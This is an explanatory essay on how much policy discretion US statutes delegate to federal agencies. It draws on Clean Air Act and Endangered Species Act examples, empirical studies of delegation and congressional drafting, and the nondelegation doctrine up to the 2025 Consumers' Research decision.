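# How much policy discretion broad statutory delegations leave to administrators

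## What is a statutory delegation, and what counts as discretion?

A statutory delegation is a provision in a statute that authorizes an agency or official to act, make rules or decide cases. An agency is a government body that carries out statutes, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For example, Congress passed a law that leaves it to EPA to set how much benzene a refinery may release, and refineries must meet that limit.

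Discretion is the range of decisions the agency could lawfully make under such a grant. A delegation can leave the agency a lot of discretion or hardly any. When Congress ordered EPA in 1990 to write rules for coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking, it set limits in the statute of 8 percent leaking doors, 1 percent leaking lids and 16 seconds of visible emissions per charge. EPA could set stricter limits but not looser ones. Other delegations amount to little more than an instruction to do what is "appropriate".

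### From statute to action

An agency acts under a statute in two main ways. It can decide individual cases, such as permit applications, or it can use rulemaking, the procedure for issuing general rules with the force of law, usually after public comment. People harmed by the result can usually ask a federal court to review it. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs both how agencies act and how courts review their actions.

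A recent rulemaking shows the sequence. On November 21, 2025, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the part of the Interior Department that looks after most protected species, proposed changing how it protects threatened species. It published the proposal in the Federal Register (2025), the government's daily journal, and took comments until December 22. The final rule came out on July 21, 2026 and took effect on August 20, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026). The day the final rule came out, Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law organization, sent the government 60 days' notice of a lawsuit.

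Deciding a single case can take as long. In 2020 seven Utah counties applied to the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railroads, for permission to build an 88-mile line. The Board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments, wrote an environmental study of over 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. The Board then spent years defending the approval in court, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in its May 2025 decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

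How a court reviews an agency's action depends on the kind of objection. Under the APA's *Scope of review* section in the U.S. Code, judges "decide all relevant questions of law". They set aside action that exceeds the agency's authority or violates the Constitution, and they can compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. For choices within the agency's authority, they apply the milder arbitrary-and-capricious test. As the Supreme Court described it in the railroad case, judges ask only whether the action was reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether they agree with it. They also consider only the grounds the agency gave at the time, a rule that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restated in 2021. An agency can therefore lose a case over a decision it had the authority to make because it gave poor reasons, and can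 often make the same decision again with better ones.

### Broad words and ambiguous words

Ambiguity is uncertainty about what a statute's words mean. It differs from breadth, though both leave a reader unsure what the agency will do. Goodson's *Discretion Is Not (Chevron) Deference* illustrates the difference with the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. (Chevron deference was the rule, from 1984 to 2024, that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.) "Stationary source" could mean a single device that emits pollution, all such devices in one plant, or both, so a factory with forty smokestacks might be one source or forty. Once somebody picks a meaning, the phrase leaves little to decide.

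"Appropriate", by contrast, has a plain meaning that many actions fit, as in an instruction to regulate where "appropriate and necessary". Goodson calls such terms "unambiguously open-ended" and treats them as an explicit grant of discretion, in the dictionary's sense of "latitude of choice within certain legal bounds". To stay within those bounds, the agency has to consider the relevant factors and serve the purposes for which Congress gave it the power.

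The use of a lot of land can depend on the meaning of one narrow word. The Endangered Species Act forbids people to "take" an endangered animal, and Bracewell (2026), another law firm, quotes the Act's definition of "take", a list of ten verbs that includes "harm". For decades, under the government's regulations, a logging company harmed an owl by felling the trees it nested in, at least where the felling actually killed or injured owls. In July 2026 the two wildlife agencies withdrew their regulatory definition of "harm".

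The distinction between ambiguity and discretion matters in court because, since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference, judges resolve ambiguity themselves but must still respect a grant of discretion. Judges have sometimes confused the two. In a 2013 case on electricity markets, a federal appeals court called "just and reasonable" an ambiguous term, which Goodson considers a plain mistake. He seems right about that phrase, and Brett Kavanaugh, a critic of Chevron deference, made the same distinction in a 2016 article before he joined the Supreme Court. But Goodson concedes that some terms fall between "reasonable" and "stationary source", and that only context can show whether they are ambiguous or grant discretion.

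### Three provisions

According to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992), EPA had wide discretion over hazardous air pollutants before 1990 and issued standards for only seven substances in two decades. Congress then rewrote that section of the Clean Air Act, listing the pollutants by name and tying the limits to what industry already achieves. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, the standard for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of sources in a category, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30 sources.

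EPA decides which plants the 12 percent is drawn from, because the statute allows it to create subcategories and to distinguish "classes, types, and sizes" of source within them. Suppose 100 plants make the same product, 50 by a process that emits 2 units of a pollutant and 50 by an older process that emits 10. If EPA puts them all in one category, the best 12 plants emit 2 units each, and every plant has to get down to 2. If EPA makes each process its own subcategory, the best 6 of the older plants emit 10, and the minimum doesn't require any plant to cut its emissions. The size of a subcategory also matters, because in a subcategory of ten plants the best five are half the group. The average of the best plants sets only the minimum. Beyond that, EPA must require the greatest reduction it "determines is achievable", taking into account cost, energy needs and side effects on health and the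 environment.

The second provision governs which species the government protects. Under the U.S. Code section *Determination of endangered species and threatened species*, the Secretary of the Interior, or for most marine species the Secretary of Commerce, must decide whether a species is endangered or threatened because of any of five factors: loss of habitat, overuse, disease or predation, inadequate existing regulation, and "other natural or manmade factors". The fifth factor covers whatever the first four miss, so the list does very little to limit the Secretary's discretion. The requirement to decide "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available" limits it a good deal more, because the Secretary may not consider the cost of protection.

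The Endangered Species Act defines endangered and threatened species by their danger of extinction, now or within the foreseeable future, but Congress specified neither a probability nor a number of years. If biologists estimate that a salamander has a 15 percent chance of dying out within fifty years, the Secretary still has to decide whether that risk is high enough to list the species. The Secretary can also find that a listing is "warranted but precluded," meaning that the species qualifies but other pending proposals come first.

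Congress itself wrote the prohibitions that protect endangered species, but the third provision leaves those for threatened species to the Secretary. The Secretary "shall issue such regulations as he deems necessary and advisable" for the conservation of threatened species and may extend to them any of the prohibitions that protect endangered species. The words "he deems" make the Secretary's own judgment part of the legal test.

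The Fish and Wildlife Service has used these words in opposite ways. Early on it adopted a "blanket rule", which automatically gave a threatened species nearly all the protections of an endangered one unless the Service wrote a special rule for it. The Service dropped the blanket rule for new listings in 2019, restored it in 2024 and dropped it again in 2026. The National Marine Fisheries Service, which applies the same sentence to marine species, has always set protections species by species. Under the 2026 rule, the Fish and Wildlife Service must weigh economic as well as conservation effects when it writes protections. Beveridge & Diamond contrast this with the decision to list a species, in which the Service still may not consider costs.

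An official's discretion may therefore include choosing whether to act, when, how strictly, for whom, by what means, and how to weigh conflicting aims. The three provisions leave these choices open to very different degrees.

| Choice | Clean Air Act: the 12 percent floor | Endangered Species Act: listing | Endangered Species Act: protective rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | Duty to regulate every listed category | Duty to answer petitions; the outcome turns on the data | Duty to issue what the Secretary deems necessary; power to add further bans |
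| When | Deadlines 2 to 10 years after November 1990; review at least every 8 years | First finding within 90 days if practicable, second within 12 months; "precluded" listings wait | No fixed deadline |
| How strictly | Floor fixed by formula; EPA may go further | Endangered, threatened or neither | Anything from a few prohibitions to the full set |
| For whom | EPA draws the subcategories | Which population to assess as a unit | Which activities to exempt |
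| By what means | An emission limit, or work practices where a limit is not feasible | Listing by regulation only | Bans, exceptions, general or species-specific rules |
| How to weigh aims | Cost and energy count only above the floor | No weighing against cost | Conservation and cost, with no weights in the statute |

The first row usually depends on whether the statute says "shall" or "may". An agency can limit the discretion that "may" gives it. Congress provided that the Secretary "may exclude" an area from a species' critical habitat, the land and water essential to its conservation, if the benefits of excluding it outweigh the benefits of including it. Under a second rule of July 2026, the Fish and Wildlife Service must exclude such an area unless the species would go extinct as a result. The Service used its discretion under the unchanged statute to limit its future choices, and a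 later rulemaking could remove that limit.

### Law, fact and policy

Lawyers sort the questions an agency faces into law, fact and policy. What "best performing" means is a question of law, and what the plants emit is a question of fact. Whether to go beyond the floor when that would eliminate jobs is a question of policy, a choice among courses the statute permits. The category determines how much courts defer to the agency. Under the APA, as the Supreme Court read it in *Loper Bright*, courts decide questions of law for themselves and review an agency's factfinding and policymaking deferentially.

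The lines are least clear when an official applies a statutory word to particular facts. In 1941 the Supreme Court accepted an agency's conclusion that a coal-burning railroad was not a coal "producer", and in 1944 it accepted a labor board's conclusion that newsboys were "employees". But that same year it overrode the federal price administrator on whether a warehouse was a "public utility", which looks like the same sort of question. In *Loper Bright* the Court acknowledged that its record on such questions was "far from consistent".

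The Utah railroad case is a modern example of the problem. The law on environmental studies requires a "detailed" statement. An appeals court threw out the Board's approval of the line because the 3,600-page study did not go far enough into the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the meaning of "detailed" is a question of law for judges, but that how much detail a given study needs is mostly a question of fact, and so for the agency. It is unclear how much this leaves for judges to decide about what "detailed" means.

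Factual findings can also involve policy judgments. The salamander's 15 percent risk is an estimate that better data could correct, but no data could show whether that risk is too high to accept. The Secretary must decide that while making what the statute treats as a scientific finding.

Law and policy are the hardest pair to separate, and the blanket rule shows why separating them matters. In the 2025 proposal in the Federal Register, the Fish and Wildlife Service gave a legal reason for dropping the rule, that the "single, best meaning" of the statute requires a decision for each species. It "separately" gave a policy reason, that tailored rules work better because they cut redundant permits and direct limited staff to the actual threats. The press release for the final rule, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform*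 (2026), combined energy independence and "the best reading of the law" in one sentence. If the legal reason is correct, no future Secretary can bring the blanket rule back without a new statute, but if only the policy reason holds, the next administration can restore it with a reasoned explanation. Earthjustice reads the same sentence of the statute as a command to keep threatened species from sliding toward extinction, which the Service carried out through the blanket rule for most of fifty years.

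The scholar Louis Jaffe wrote in 1965, in a passage the Court quoted in *Loper Bright*, that whether an agency has discretion at all is a question of law. Judges set the limits of that discretion, but someone still has to make the choices within them. This leaves open how much room for choice remains across federal law as a whole, and who exercises it.

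## How much of federal law is left for administrators to settle, and why?

Nobody has measured what share of federal law Congress leaves to administrators, but several researchers have measured things close to it. The simplest method is to count the provisions in statutes that delegate authority. Nine major statutes on the environment and natural resources, including the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, contain more than 1,500 such provisions. About 40 empower an agency to define a term, about 120 to set up or run a plan or program, and more than 210 to set or approve a standard. "Appropriate" appears about 130 times and "reasonable" about 100 times in passages about agency decisions. The Supreme Court gave these kinds of language as examples of delegated discretion in *Loper Bright*.

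The definitions, programs and standards make up at most a quarter of the total. Under the other provisions, agencies collect data, hand out grants, issue permits, sign contracts and report to Congress. Each of these provisions adds one to the count, but the discretion they leave varies enormously. In the main federal law on solid waste, Congress told EPA to work with other government bodies and publish "suggested guidelines for solid waste management", but said almost nothing about what the guidelines should contain. In the law on cleaning up toxic sites, it ordered EPA to study Love Canal, a neighborhood of Niagara Falls, New York, with chemical waste under it. EPA had to assess the risks of living there, compare the contamination with that in similar communities, and consider other uses for the land.

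Most often, Congress gives the agency a real decision and a list of factors to consider. For instance, EPA may revise certain vehicle emission standards to protect public health or welfare, "taking costs, energy, and safety into account". The count can't measure how much such a list narrows the agency's choice. It is also based only on the statutory text, though courts can widen or narrow a provision by interpreting it.

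### Measuring whole laws

Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, counted laws instead of provisions. They checked the significant federal laws of 1947 to 2016 against a database of agency regulatory activity and searched the laws' texts for delegations. More than 99 percent of the laws delegated some authority, and the number of agencies receiving authority in each law rose over the period.

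Even a law in which Congress seems to have decided everything can delegate. The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, which Congress passed in 1970, is less than three pages long. Congress wrote the exact warning for cigarette packets and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television after January 1, 1971. But it also allowed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, to make rules on other tobacco advertising from July 1971, provided the Commission notified Congress first. And the Justice Department had to judge whether a packet with a small or faint warning was worth taking to court. The 99 percent figure counts this law the same as the Clean Air Act, so it shows that delegation is nearly universal but doesn't measure how much each law delegates.

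Two other political scientists, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, tried to measure the size. They took 257 important laws passed between 1947 and the early 1990s and worked from the summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, which list each law's major provisions. For each law they calculated a delegation ratio, *r*, by dividing the number of major provisions that delegate discretionary authority to the executive branch by the total number of major provisions. They then checked the law for 14 types of constraint on the executive, such as spending limits, expiry dates, public hearings, reports to Congress and a veto for Congress over the agency's rules. If *k* of the 14 types are present, the constraint term is

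*c* = (*k* / 14) × *r*

and the law's discretion score is

*d* = *r* − *c*.

A hypothetical law with ten provisions, four of which delegate, has a delegation ratio of 0.4. If the law contains seven of the 14 types of constraint, *c* is half of 0.4, or 0.2. Subtracting *c* from the delegation ratio gives a discretion score of 0.2. The score would be 0.4 with no constraints and zero with all 14.

The average law in the sample had 45 major provisions, delegated authority in 28 percent of them, contained between four and five types of constraint, and scored 0.18 for discretion. Only nine laws scored above 0.5. Most high-scoring laws dealt with defense, health, social policy or the environment, including the Clean Air Act amendments of 1966 at 0.57. Laws on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage made up most of the 25 that scored zero. The 1,500 provisions in the nine environmental statutes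 therefore come from a field in which Congress has delegated freely, and would be a poor basis for judging discretion in tax law.

The average score peaked in the 1960s, dropped in the 1980s and fell over the whole period. Legislators kept delegating in about the same share of provisions but attached more constraints.

The index has a serious weakness because it gives every delegation equal weight, regardless of importance. In the invented law, one delegation might let the agency decide how much mercury factories may emit, while the other three let it design forms. The law would still score 0.2 if all four were as important as the mercury one. The index also weights constraints equally, so a duty to send Congress an annual report lowers the score as much as a congressional veto does. Bolton and Thrower object that the index covers only a small subset of legislation and overlooks key aspects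 of the bills it does cover.

Because Epstein and O'Halloran worked from summaries, they also missed smaller delegations. They scored the Internal Revenue Code of 1954 as containing no delegation in any of its 71 major provisions, but the Code lets the Treasury Secretary decide when and on what conditions banks may accept tax payments. Omissions like this help explain why they found no delegation in about a tenth of their laws, while Clouser McCann and Shipan put the figure below one percent.

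### Measuring text

Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Deliberate Discretion?*, measured discretion by counting the words in a statute. They reasoned that a longer law on the same subject contains more instructions and leaves less discretion. Their main American evidence came from state laws that introduced managed care into Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Idaho's legislature passed a short, general law authorizing an agency to set up the system, while Texas's passed a longer one that specified much more of the system itself. Long statutes generally dealt more with policy than with procedure, which supports using length as a rough measure of policy detail.

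Using length to measure how much discretion laws leave works best when the laws do the same job. A thousand-page law may be long because it creates fifty programs, each with its own grant of discretion. A phrase like "as the Secretary may deem appropriate" can also give back the discretion that a page of detail removed.

*Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (2021) describes a program that analyzes the grammar of each sentence in state laws to find who may or must do what. It distinguishes "the Commissioner may issue permits," which gives power to an official, from "applicants may appeal," which does not. It matched human coders better than a count of words like "may" and "shall" did, though it still made a fair number of errors. State legislatures wrote more detailed laws after reforms made agencies more independent, as Huber and Shipan would have expected. But analyzing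 a law's grammar doesn't show how many different permit decisions would be lawful.

Pacific Legal Foundation's *A database to track the administrative state like never before* has the largest count, with more than 56,000 delegations traced through the Code of Federal Regulations, the collected rules of the federal agencies. The Foundation, a law firm that litigates against broad delegations, classed 37 percent as "general" grants of power and the rest as "specific". This split comes closer to an answer than the other figures do, but a specific delegation can still leave a lot open. For example, Congress was about as specific as it ever gets when it tied emission limits to the best-performing 12 percent of plants, yet EPA can change the limits by grouping plants into different subcategories.

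*Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions* (Bull 2025) examines how detailed the statutes were behind the major regulatory actions of two separate years. Bull concludes that Congress can write detailed laws and historically has done so, but accepts that it hardly ever sets standards that require technical fact-finding, such as a limit on lead in drinking water. The limits Congress set for coke ovens in 1990 were a rare exception.

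Some writers compare the volume of rules with the volume of laws, but this comparison doesn't measure discretion. Gordon (2019), in *Nondelegation*, put the U.S. Code at about 22 million words and the Code of Federal Regulations at more than 103 million, nearly five times as many. For almost a decade before that, Congress had passed fewer laws each year, not counting ceremonial ones, than agencies had issued "major" rules, the label a White House office gives to the rules with the largest effects. But a long rule may spell out something the statute already required, and a short rule may settle a great deal. When the wildlife agencies withdrew their definition of "harm" in 2026, they shortened the Code of Federal Regulations but may have changed what landowners can do across large parts of the country.

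Peterson and Napolio, in *Regulatory Productivity in Federal Administration*, gathered data on all rulemaking under significant federal laws and argue that complaints of overregulation rest on unrepresentative stories. Congress may also leave less to administrators than legislatures in other countries do. Canadian law delegates much more than American law, according to Legal Planet's *Does the US have a delegation problem* (2019), and the limited evidence from other wealthy democracies suggests that they also delegate more.

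These figures measure different things, so they can't be averaged, and no single one holds for every statute. The 99 percent is a share of laws, the 28 percent a share of major provisions, and the 37 percent a share of delegations. None is a share of the decisions someone has to make. Franchino (2023), in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, finds "hardly a consensus" even on how to measure the constraints in a statute. In *A New Measure of U.S. Public Agency Policy Discretion*, Smith and Yackee study agencies rather than statutes, because agency leaders act on their own sense of how much discretion they have. The older measures still suggest, roughly, that nearly every important law leaves something to an agency but most of the major provisions in those laws do not.

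### Why legislators delegate

Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress to a company that can make a part or buy it from a supplier. Congress can settle a detail in committee or leave it to an agency, and both choices have drawbacks.

Committees trade favors, and their members are seldom specialists. The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 was extremely detailed, setting import duties product by product, but Congress left much of the work on those duties to the industries that wanted protection. Committees also have less incentive than agencies to become expert, because the full chamber can rewrite whatever they propose, while an agency can put what it learns directly into a rule.

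When lawmakers leave a decision to an agency, the agency may want a different policy and depart from what they intended. Political scientists call this bureaucratic drift, and it can happen even when the agency is formally subject to Congress. Suppose the House wants a pollution limit of 10 units, the Senate 20 and the President 30, and they enact a vague law that they expect to produce a limit of about 20. The head of the agency would like 40. If the agency sets the limit at 40, all three will agree on a new law to lower it. If the agency sets it at 30, the President will veto any change, so the limit will stay at 30 unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto.

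Congress attaches constraints to delegations partly to keep agencies from drifting away from the policies it wants. Epstein and O'Halloran predict that Congress will delegate more when the President shares its preferences, because drift is then less of a concern, and when the subject is complex, because expertise is then more valuable.

Legislators can also delegate more comfortably if they can easily find out what an agency is doing. They don't have to hold constant hearings, because a company or an environmental group that dislikes a rule will complain. This "fire alarm" oversight may explain why Congress so rarely punishes an agency by cutting its budget or rewriting its mandate. But punishments would also be rare if Congress had lost control of the agencies, so their rarity is weak evidence for either explanation.

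Another explanation is that legislators delegate to avoid blame. A member of Congress can vote for clean air and then protest the cost to local factories when EPA works out what clean air requires. Schoenbrod (2023), a law professor who has criticized delegation for decades, argues that Congress does more with its powers than it can take responsibility for, and so hands much of the responsibility to agencies. In earlier work he argued that Congress could find the time to write detailed laws if it wanted to.

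Epstein and O'Halloran reply that a Congress trying to avoid difficult choices would not write its own laws on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage, which are as contentious as anything it deals with. Their list of zero-discretion laws only partly supports this reply. It includes Social Security increases in 1952 and 1973, a minimum wage increase in 1955 and tax reductions in 1965 and 1975. Legislators who wanted credit for good news and distance from bad news would write those laws in detail. But the list also includes a 1950 excess profits tax, which must have displeased the companies that paid it. Epstein and O'Halloran themselves think the political reward in tax law comes from granting special breaks rather than from setting overall rates. Their better argument is the downward trend in discretion. If Congress delegates to escape hard choices, those choices would have to have become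 easier since the 1960s, which is hard to believe.

According to *Legislating for Litigation*, legislators also have more reason to specify policy in a statute when they rely on private lawsuits to enforce it. Otherwise, judges and litigants will fill in the details, and Congress has a harder time controlling them than it does an agency.

### What the drafters reported

These theories mostly treat Congress as a single decision-maker. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Gluck and Bressman interviewed 137 congressional staff in 2011 and 2012, asking each the same 171 questions. They chose staff because staff, rather than members of Congress, draft the text of statutes. Most of those interviewed were committee lawyers, and the two parties and two chambers were almost equally represented.

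Ninety-nine percent of the drafters recognized the need for consensus as a reason for ambiguity, 93 percent the complexity of the issue, 92 percent a lack of time, and 91 percent a wish to leave the decision to an agency. Seventy-seven percent also acknowledged that drafters sometimes don't know the best answer. Gluck and Bressman did not ask what the respondents meant by ambiguity, so the answers probably also cover broad words and omissions.

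The 91 percent is the share of drafters who gave delegation as a reason, not the share of gaps that Congress leaves on purpose. A drafter who had delegated once would count the same as one who did it in every bill. The respondents were also volunteers from a pool of about 650. Where Gluck and Bressman could check, the respondents were older than their colleagues and came from higher-ranked law schools.

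The drafters distinguished sharply between the gaps they meant agencies to fill and the ones they didn't. Ninety-nine percent said that drafters intend agencies to fill in details of implementation, and 93 percent said the same of questions within an agency's expertise. Only 28 percent said it of major policy questions, 33 percent of questions of major political significance, and 38 percent of questions of major economic significance. This is some evidence against the idea that Congress delegates to avoid blame, though the drafters have an interest in presenting their institution well. Some admitted that they don't always act on these intentions, with one saying that "sometimes you have to punt."

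Respondents also confirmed that delegation depends on trust, and that this trust depends on more than party. Forty percent said it often or always mattered whether one party controlled both Congress and the White House, while 22 percent said it rarely or never did. Some also considered future administrations: "If you don't think about the next administration, you're a fool." Others cared more about the particular agency or the person in charge of it. One cited a 2008 product safety law that its drafters had made very specific because they knew of problems at the agency that would carry it out.

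Chevron deference was still in force when the interviews took place. It was the best-known legal rule in the survey. 82 percent of respondents knew it by name, and 58 percent said it played a role in their drafting. Many saw it as a reason to write more precisely, because they expected courts to side with the agency on anything unclear. Few considered it a reason to leave things unclear, although 45 percent agreed that deference let them do so, knowing that agencies could fill the gaps.

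### Deliberate and accidental gaps

Nobody knows how many gaps are deliberate, and counting them would be difficult because the text of a statute seldom shows why a detail is missing. The Endangered Species Act, for example, does not specify how high a risk of extinction is too high. Congress may have left this out because it trusted biologists, because its members disagreed, or because nobody raised the question, and the text would be the same in each case.

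Some gaps in statutes are almost certainly accidents. The Supreme Court has had to decide whether to accept agencies' readings of "charge", "percentile" and "student", the last in a tax case about doctors training at a hospital. A legislator who wanted to leave a decision to an agency would be unlikely to do it by using the word "student". Gluck and Bressman doubt that drafters can often predict which words will cause a dispute.

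The way Congress works makes drafting accidents likely. Bressman and Gluck report in the second part of *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* that staffing, structure and process shape the details of drafting more than the courts' rules of interpretation do. Several committees may write parts of one statute and use the same word differently, and party leaders may combine their work into one enormous bill shortly before the vote.

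The reason legislators left a gap in a law determines what an official can infer from it about their wishes. For example, a law might require hospitals to report infections "promptly". If the sponsors didn't know what was practical and wanted the health department to work it out, their instruction to the department is to choose a deadline that suits the law's purpose.

But perhaps one party wanted two days and the other thirty, and they settled on "promptly" because both could vote for it. Then there is no agreed number for the department to find. It might fairly infer that sixty days is too long, but if it picks ten, it is making a choice that Congress avoided. Gaps like this are probably common, since 99 percent of the drafters recognized the need for consensus as a cause of ambiguity.

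Or perhaps the dispute is over patients whom a hospital treats at home, a group nobody in Congress thought about. An official can ask which answer would serve the law's purpose, but laws usually have more than one. The goal of full reporting would favor including these patients, while the goal of sparing hospitals unnecessary paperwork might favor leaving them out. If Congress never decided how to balance the two, there is no further congressional intent for the official to find.

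Congress sometimes settles a question but leaves the answer out of the law. Twenty-one of the 137 drafters volunteered that some details don't belong in statutory text, even when everybody agrees on them. They put these details in committee reports, which explain a bill to other members and to the agencies but are not enacted. One drafter described this material as "a storage place for things that would make legislation too bulky". The practice is routine in spending laws, and 32 percent of the drafters explained that Congress uses the committee report to direct money to particular projects.

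Whether anyone has to follow such a report is a separate question. Ninety-two percent of the drafters thought that legislative history, the record of a bill's passage, was useful to a court looking for Congress's intent, and most rated committee reports very reliable. The Supreme Court, by contrast, gives the reports on spending laws particularly little weight, though agencies do not lightly ignore them.

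Some scholars doubt that there is any congressional intent to find. Manning (2015) considers the drafters' survey illuminating but thinks it does not change the case for skepticism. *Reclaiming the Legal Fiction of Congressional Delegation* (Bressman) sets out a related complaint from critics of Chevron deference. They argued that the courts' talk of an intention to delegate was a fiction, because Congress is unlikely to think about who should interpret its statutes. Gluck and Bressman found this partly true, since their respondents said that ambiguity sometimes signals a wish to delegate but often does not. Skepticism seems justified for compromises like the one over "promptly", and even more so for the home patients. It is much less persuasive where Congress has written into the statute that the Secretary shall decide.

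Congress often adds a general clause to cover gaps it has not foreseen. In the main law on federal public lands, for example, it told the Secretary of the Interior to issue rules "to carry out the purposes of this Act". Of the drafters surveyed, 88 percent said that a power to make rules after public comment was often or always relevant to whether they meant an agency to fill gaps. A clause like this can let the agency fill a gap Congress left by accident, but the Secretary must still decide what the purposes require and which should give way when they conflict.

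## How vague may a statute be before it is unconstitutional?

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving that power away. In practice almost any delegation survives, even one that tells a Secretary to issue whatever regulations he "deems necessary and advisable." The Supreme Court has only twice struck down a statute for leaving the executive branch too much discretion, both times in 1935, and in June 2026 it turned away a company that asked it to revive the doctrine.

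The rule is hard to enforce because nobody can carry out a law without making some choices. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1989 that once judges accept this, they are arguing "not over a point of principle but over a question of degree".

### The intelligible principle

The Court's test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a dispute over customs duties. Congress had set the duty on barium dioxide at four cents a pound and had let the President raise or lower it by up to half to offset the difference between production costs at home and abroad. An importer objected that only Congress could set the rate. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the President an "intelligible principle" to follow.

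The Supreme Court gave the leading modern account of the test in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025). Congress must make clear the general policy the agency has to pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Judges also ask whether the standards allow courts and the public to tell if the agency has obeyed them. Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. It can give very little to an agency that has to define "country elevators", a kind of grain store, but must give much more to one whose rules will affect the whole economy.

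Both laws that failed came from the early New Deal. In *Panama Refining*, Congress had let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas, without saying when or why he should. In *Schechter Poultry*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries, with little guidance beyond a hope of reviving the economy. In *Herman Avery Gundy, Petitioner v. United States*, Justice Neil Gorsuch (2019) recounts what followed. A group of New York poultry butchers wrote their own trade's code, and it often made it a crime to let customers choose individual chickens. Prosecutors brought dozens of counts against the Schechters, who were kosher butchers, and won convictions on some, including one for selling an allegedly unfit chicken. Justice Benjamin Cardozo called the law "delegation running riot", and the Court struck it down.

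Since 1935 the Court has upheld instructions to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates for natural gas, and to prevent companies from distributing voting power "unfairly or inequitably" among shareholders. In 2001, in *Whitman v. American Trucking*, it upheld an instruction to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The American Constitution Society (2019), a progressive lawyers' group, also lists "fair and equitable rates" among the phrases upheld.

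These phrases are vague on their own, but judges uphold them by reading them together with the rest of the statute. The Supreme Court has explained that "public interest" in a regulatory law takes its meaning from that law's purposes, rather than from the public good in general. A broadcasting regulator must therefore use the phrase to serve the aims of broadcasting law. Judges often interpret a statute to find the limits that Congress was required to set, and the 2025 case is a good example of how far they will go.

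### A fund with no fixed size

In 1996 Congress required telephone companies, or carriers, to pay into a fund that subsidizes communications for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, works out the payments each quarter with a simple formula:

contribution factor = projected expenses of the fund / projected revenue of the carriers

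Each carrier pays that fraction of its projected revenue. At a factor of 25 percent, a carrier that expects $100 million in revenue pays $25 million, and it may pass the cost on to its customers. Congress told the FCC to collect what is "sufficient" to support "universal service", but set no rate or maximum.

When the FCC proposed a factor of 25.2 percent for early 2022, a nonprofit called Consumers' Research asked for zero, then went to court. A federal appeals court ruled in its favor. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan.

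Kagan read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum. The FCC must raise enough to pay for its programs, but it may not raise much more. Similarly, a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions by ordering 500 boxes of pizza.

A ceiling of this kind means little unless something also limits the programs, because an extravagant program needs an extravagant budget, which would then count as "sufficient". So the Court turned to what the FCC may pay for. A substantial majority of residential customers must already subscribe to the service. The service must also be available at affordable rates and be "essential to education, public health, or public safety", which excludes luxuries.

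Affordability is the vaguest of these requirements, because a large enough subsidy makes anything affordable to the person who gets it. Kagan answered that subsidies that large would force carriers to pay so much into the fund that they could no longer serve other customers affordably, and the statute's affordability principle protects those customers too. Together, the criteria exclude a good deal. For instance, the FCC could not subsidize an ultra-fast gaming connection that one household in twenty buys.

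But the Court reached this result by reading the statute more strictly than the FCC had. Congress told the agency to "consider" how essential and how widely used a service is. Since 1997 the FCC had taken this to mean that it must consider every criterion but that a service need not meet them all. The Court held that a service must meet each one, which left the FCC with less discretion than it had claimed, even though it won the case. The government's own lawyer had accepted that reading at oral argument. Gorsuch, who dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, accused the majority of rewriting the law. His objection is well supported on the word "consider", since courts have usually held that an agency can consider a factor without giving it any particular weight. He also pointed out that the new reading puts in doubt a multibillion-dollar rural broadband program from 2017,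 which pays for some speeds that most customers had not yet adopted.

Consumers' Research wanted a simpler rule, that Congress must set a numeric limit on any power to raise revenue. The Supreme Court had already refused, in 1928 and 1989, to make a special rule for taxes. Requiring a number would also threaten many other laws, including the one that lets the Federal Reserve Board charge the regional Federal Reserve Banks "sufficient" sums to cover its expenses. And the number could be too high to limit anything, since a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would be constitutional under this rule, but a tightly worded law without a figure would not. Gorsuch replied that even an absurd cap would force members of Congress to defend it to the people who pay the phone bills. That is a fair point about accountability, but the FCC would have just as much discretion with a $5 trillion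 cap as with none.

The FCC can still choose between making a service cheaper for the people who already receive help and extending it to more people. It can also add new services as technology changes and adopt further principles if they are consistent with the statute. These choices determine how much carriers must pay. Suppose the carriers expect $8 billion in revenue next quarter. If the FCC offers a discount that costs $2 billion, the factor is 25 percent, and if it offers a deeper one that costs $2.4 billion, the factor is 30 percent. Either amount is sufficient for the program the FCC has picked.

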